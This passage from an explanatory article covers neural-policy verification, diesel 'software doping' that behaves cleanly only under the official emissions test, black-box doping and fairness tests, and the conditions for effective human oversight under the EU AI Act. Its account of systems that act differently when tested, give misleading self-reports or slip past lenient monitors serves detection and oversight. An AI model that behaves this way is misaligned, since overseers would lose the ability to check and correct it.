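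An early form of the method needed full access to the network, a formal model of the task, and conditions that people had to supply by hand, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) noted. The program now finds further conditions itself, but it still needs the access and the model. It also has to check repeatedly what the network would do, which becomes computationally demanding. For methods that translate a policy into logical constraints, the computation required in the worst case grows exponentially with network size, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026).

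One way round this is to use a network that is easier to analyse. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tested networks whose inner nodes are logical formulas, such as "the truck is at the depot and has no packages". Each network had one layer of 128, 256 or 512 such nodes. It learned to imitate an ordinary neural network by copying either that network's chosen action or its scores for all the actions.

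The tests covered 26 planning tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering packages on icy roads and a simplified logistics problem from Airbus. Some of the tasks have more than 10⁴⁴ possible states, far too many to check one by one. The program had 24 hours for each policy. The results for formula networks that took their basic conditions from the description of the task were:

| Type of network | Average share of simulated runs that reached the goal | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer in 24 hours |
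|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 83% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network copying actions | 82% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network copying scores | 57% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification finished for 5 of the ordinary networks, compared with 12 and 16 of the formula networks. It could also be much faster, with the time falling in one case from over six hours to 43 seconds. The comparison favours the formula networks somewhat, because Putrich and colleagues trained several for each task and counted the one with the best verification result.

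The number of policies proved safe did not rise, however. Most of the additional answers were proofs that a policy was unsafe, which simulation can often show with less computation. Putrich and colleagues ran the 21 ordinary networks for which verification gave no answer and found unsafe behaviour in 18. Simulation can't prove that a policy is safe. Verification can, but it did so on at most four of the 26 tasks with any one type of network. The formula networks that copied scores were proved safe as often as the ordinary ones but reached the goal much less often.

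Putrich and colleagues do not say how large the ordinary networks were. The formula networks, with at most 512 logical nodes, are far smaller than networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Their rules averaged six to eight conditions when the conditions came from the task description. A person can read a rule of that length, but the network chooses an action by adding up the weighted results of many such rules. The researchers did not test whether people could follow this calculation, or try to work out which rules had caused an unsafe run.

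## Can people use perspicuity to inspect, oversee and hold systems to account?

Hermanns's main example of software that outsiders could not inspect is the diesel emissions scandal. For more than ten years, manufacturers sold millions of diesel cars whose software cleaned the exhaust properly during the official emissions test but often much less well on the road. Hermanns said in a joint interview with Steffen that this had caused thousands of premature deaths in Europe. About seven years after the scandal broke, courts were still working partly on deciphering the software.

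Hermanns blamed complexity, saying the systems were "so complex that their workings remained hidden". But the cheating itself was simple, and *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) called recognising the test a "trivial software engineering task". At the time, the European Union used a single test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which prescribes a car's speed for each of 1,180 seconds on rollers in a laboratory. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) notes that Volkswagen's software worked as expected only in or very close to those conditions. Complexity may have helped to hide the trick, but outsiders were also barred from looking at the code.

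Researchers call such behaviour software doping, meaning hidden functions that serve the manufacturer against the interest of the user or society. A printer that rejects another company's compatible cartridges is a milder case. Manufacturers have reason to find and fix bugs, but they add doping deliberately, so someone else has to discover it in the finished product, usually without seeing the code.

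### Testing a car without its code

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a way to do this. The idea is that a small departure from the standard test should cause only a small change in emissions. Let i be the speeds in the standard test and i′ the speeds in another test, and let o and o′ be the resulting emissions. In its simplest form, the condition for a "robustly clean" car is that for every moment k:

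If d_In(i, i′) ≤ κ_i at every moment up to k, then d_Out(o, o′) ≤ κ_o at moment k.

Here d_In is the difference in speed, d_Out is the difference in emissions, and the two values of κ (kappa) are the largest differences allowed. Once the driver's speed differs from the standard speeds by more than κ_i, the condition no longer limits the car's emissions.

Real cars do not behave identically on every run, so the full definition requires each possible result of one test to have a close match among the possible results of the other, and vice versa. A failed test counts against the car, but no amount of testing can confirm that it meets the definition, because a tester sees one run at a time and cannot rule out results that have not yet occurred.

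The researchers tested a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. It reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx) by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine through a valve that software controls. This can cost performance, so a manufacturer might be tempted to do less of it outside the test. They set κ_i at 15 km/h and κ_o at 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and a human driver followed three speed profiles on the rollers:

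| Test | Change to the standard speeds | NOx (mg/km) | CO₂ (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | None | 180 | 189 |
| PowerNEDC | Harder acceleration at four points | 204 | 186 |
| SineNEDC | A wave of up to 5 km/h above and below, repeating about every 13 seconds | 584 | 182 |

Both altered tests stayed within 15 km/h of the standard one as driven. PowerNEDC raised NOx by only 24 mg/km, but SineNEDC raised it by 404 mg/km, more than twice the allowed difference. The car emitted slightly less carbon dioxide in SineNEDC, so higher fuel use does not explain the increase in NOx.

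This is strong evidence that the car's clean result did not carry over to slightly different driving, but weaker evidence of deliberate doping. Even the standard test gave 180 mg/km, above the legal laboratory limit of 80. Biewer and colleagues noted that their figure did not match the car's data sheet, probably because they had not calibrated the set-up and had none of the manufacturer's optimisations. They also reported on only one car, so there is no comparison with a car known to be free of doping, and constant changes of speed might raise emissions in any diesel. A follow-up, *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020), recommends leaving out test cycles for which physics could explain drastically higher emissions. It also allows for a driver who is up to two seconds early or late, and reports that a method without this allowance would miss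 more doping cases.

The 2023 article describes a program that chooses the altered speeds. It changes the test cycle at random and usually keeps a change if it brings the car closer to violating the condition. The search can take thousands of attempts, too many to drive. Manufacturers' simulation models would be faster, but the public has no access to them, and Biewer and colleagues wrote that such models "cannot be considered trustworthy". Instead, the researchers recorded six road trips in two Audi A6 diesels and used the averages to predict emissions at each speed and acceleration.

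For the 2020 Audi, they predicted 86 mg/km of NOx on the standard cycle and found a similar cycle with a predicted 182 mg/km, an increase of 96 when only 88 was allowed. For the 2021 Audi, they predicted 9 mg/km on the standard cycle, and the worst cycle they found in 100 searches reached only 11.

The researchers did not drive either of these cycles, so the figures are forecasts. Both sides of the comparison also come from road data, so the method would miss a car that switched to a cleaner mode only in the laboratory. Driving the suspicious cycle in a laboratory could expose the switch, but the researchers left this for later work.

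### From exhaust to admissions

The same article applies the idea to software that scores people. If two applicants are alike in the respects that matter, their scores should be alike too. For a program P and two applicants i and i′, the condition becomes:

d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′))

The function f sets how far two scores may differ, given how different the applicants are. A monitoring program takes each real applicant, generates similar ones and searches for the pair that breaks this limit by the most or, if none does, comes closest to breaking it. The monitor has to run the scoring program but doesn't need access to its internal workings.

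Biewer and colleagues illustrated this with an invented university that scores applicants for a doctoral programme by their grades, a test and the ranking of their previous university. An employee, Unica, oversees the scores. Among 4,096 applicants, the monitor flags three. One of them, Alexa, has a score low enough for immediate rejection. A hypothetical applicant with the same grades and test result, from a university one place lower in the ranking, would have remained under consideration. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, and so uncovers possible racial discrimination.

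Another flagged applicant, John, has an average score, while his invented counterpart has a much lower one. Unica looks at his file, finds a test result of 13 per cent and rejects him. The monitor gives her a pair of scores to investigate, but it cannot identify which one is wrong and gives no reason for the difference. Unica must decide whether the difference is justified.

The researchers described this as a toy example that is not ready for real use. The monitor detects unfairness towards individuals only when the program itself introduces it, so a program may still be unfair even if the monitor finds nothing. It is also an open question how to choose f and how to measure the distance between two applicants, for example whether ten places in a university ranking matter as much as half a grade. A university that wanted to appear fair could choose an f so lenient that the monitor would flag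 nobody.

### Who writes the explanation?

The doping tests and the fairness monitor check a system from outside, without relying on its own explanations. This matters because a dishonest manufacturer can make those explanations misleading. A company that programs an engine to cheat can also program the dashboard to report that the car has reduced exhaust cleaning to protect the engine. The centre wants designers to build explanations in from the start, but in the diesel scandal the designers were responsible for the cheating.

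Certificates solve only part of the problem, because a manufacturer can supply a valid proof about a false model. The inspector has to connect the proof to the software that runs in the car.

Hermanns proposes a legal right to inspect the software that influences us and the things we own. In the interview he complained that people own their cars and phones but are not allowed to look at the software inside. He gave the example of an electric bike charger, whose software could start charging the battery less well once the two-year warranty has expired, and the owner would have no way of knowing.

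Steffen objected that openness might create a new safety risk. Hermanns agreed, because owners would want to change the code. An owner might sensibly limit charging to 70 per cent to make the battery last longer, but a mistake in the change could overcharge the battery and start a fire. He proposed that owners submit their modified code to a verification program, which would prove that the charger stays within its safety limits. Owners could make any change that doesn't break the proof.

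This proposal comes from POWVER, Hermanns's project on software for electric power, which is separate from the centre. According to Saarland University's *POWVER*, the European Research Council funded the project with 2.4 million euros from September 2016 to August 2021. Software-Cluster gives examples of the intended guarantees for electric bikes, such as that a battery lasts more than four and a half years in normal use, or that 20 minutes of charging is enough for 20 kilometres in 80 per cent of cases. Hermanns said the charger service "would be nice to have" and that many technical questions were still wide open.

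A right to inspect would remove the legal barrier, but inspectors would also need the expertise to use it. Hermanns said that the experts at Germany's motor transport authority can measure exhaust but know little about software analysis. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the disclosed code is the code in the car. Reading it would reveal much less if a large neural network made the decisions. External tests would therefore still help inspectors decide where to look and check what they are told.

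### Overseeing a system while it runs

Inspection usually comes after something has gone wrong, whereas human oversight is meant to catch errors while the system is in use. Since 2023 the centre has had a project on oversight, "Perspicuity and Societal Risk", which brings together computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers. Its question, according to TRR 248's *E7*, is how people must design, regulate and use systems to make effective oversight possible.

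Hermanns explained that the law relies on oversight because it is almost impossible with current AI to build, say, an admissions system that is free of discrimination. If a qualified person oversees the system and takes responsibility for its decisions, the existing rules on damages and insurance can work again. But the overseer may take the blame for decisions they had no real chance of correcting.

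Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an overseer needs in order to reduce risks. They propose four conditions:

- **Causal power:** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it, for example with a stop button that works or the authority to overrule a score.
- **Epistemic access:** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
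- **Self-control:** The overseer can decide on that action and carry it out. Somebody who is drunk, exhausted or too bored to pay attention cannot.
- **Fitting intentions:** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Experts formulate "AI ground rules" for human supervision* (2024) quotes Sterz's example of a film supervillain who meets the other three conditions but would still be unsuitable, and adds that unmotivated staff could be a problem too.

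Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility. So if an employer puts someone in front of a system that they can neither understand nor stop, then regardless of their contract, the conditions for holding that person responsible are missing.

Perspicuity mainly serves epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues suggest improving through explainability and transparency. The second Lion Air crew had the same switches as the first but lacked this access. But no explanation would have helped a pilot whose switches were broken, and one that takes too long to read could distract an overseer who is already struggling to keep up.

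The evidence on whether people can oversee AI is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people missed errors because they relied too much on the system, and other research in which they overruled accurate outputs because they trusted it too little. In a more successful approach, the system gives a person a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate on certain tasks because the system narrowed their options, not because it explained itself.

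### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, which include software for university admissions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, documents a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in summer 2025 where Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor in Dresden, summarised this duty. Under Articles 14 and 26, oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It must take place while the system is in use, and the overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.

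The Act contains few technical details. The provider, who develops the system, decides which measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer, who uses it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These rules match the first two of Sterz's conditions fairly well, but they do not specify how much an overseer has to understand or how to check this. Lauber-Rönsberg asked when oversight counts as sufficiently effective, and what happens with products that have no deployer, such as smart toys.

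Participants in the seminar, several of them members of the centre, went on to write *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough to show that an organisation's oversight works. They distinguish doing a task from overseeing it, and divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, a radiologist corrects a faulty report in real time. A developer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy over many scans and retrains the system. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to enforce legal and contractual duties.

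This division helps with errors that no single overseer can see. Unica might accept each of a hundred slightly low scores without noticing that they all belong to applicants from the same group. Biewer and colleagues had suggested recording the fairness monitor's results so that somebody could look for such patterns. Each layer needs different information, so an explanation written for the radiologist won't be enough for the developer.

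Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They accept that people may be unable to oversee some systems. Better explanations would not solve that problem, and the remaining options are to restrict the use of such a system or not to use it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

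Hermanns told Steffen that, according to some psychological studies, people tend to trust computers more than humans, and explanations do not necessarily increase that trust. Putting it simply, he said that people seem to trust a system more when it is mysterious and less once they understand how it works. These findings challenge the common argument that explanations make users trust a system.

This would be a serious objection if trust were the goal, but Hermanns thinks the better goal is trustworthiness, meaning that a system deserves the trust people place in it. An explanation that makes users more suspicious of an unreliable system has succeeded. A pilot who learned that MCAS relied on a single sensor would have had good reason to trust it less.

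Trustworthiness is a better aim but harder to demonstrate. A questionnaire can measure whether people trust a system, but showing that their trust is justified requires comparing how much they rely on the system with how well it performs. For Biewer and colleagues, the ability that matters is judging when to rely on an output and when to reject it. They worried that their own monitor could impair this judgement, since users might take the absence of a warning as proof that a score is fair. To test this, they planned a study in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor.
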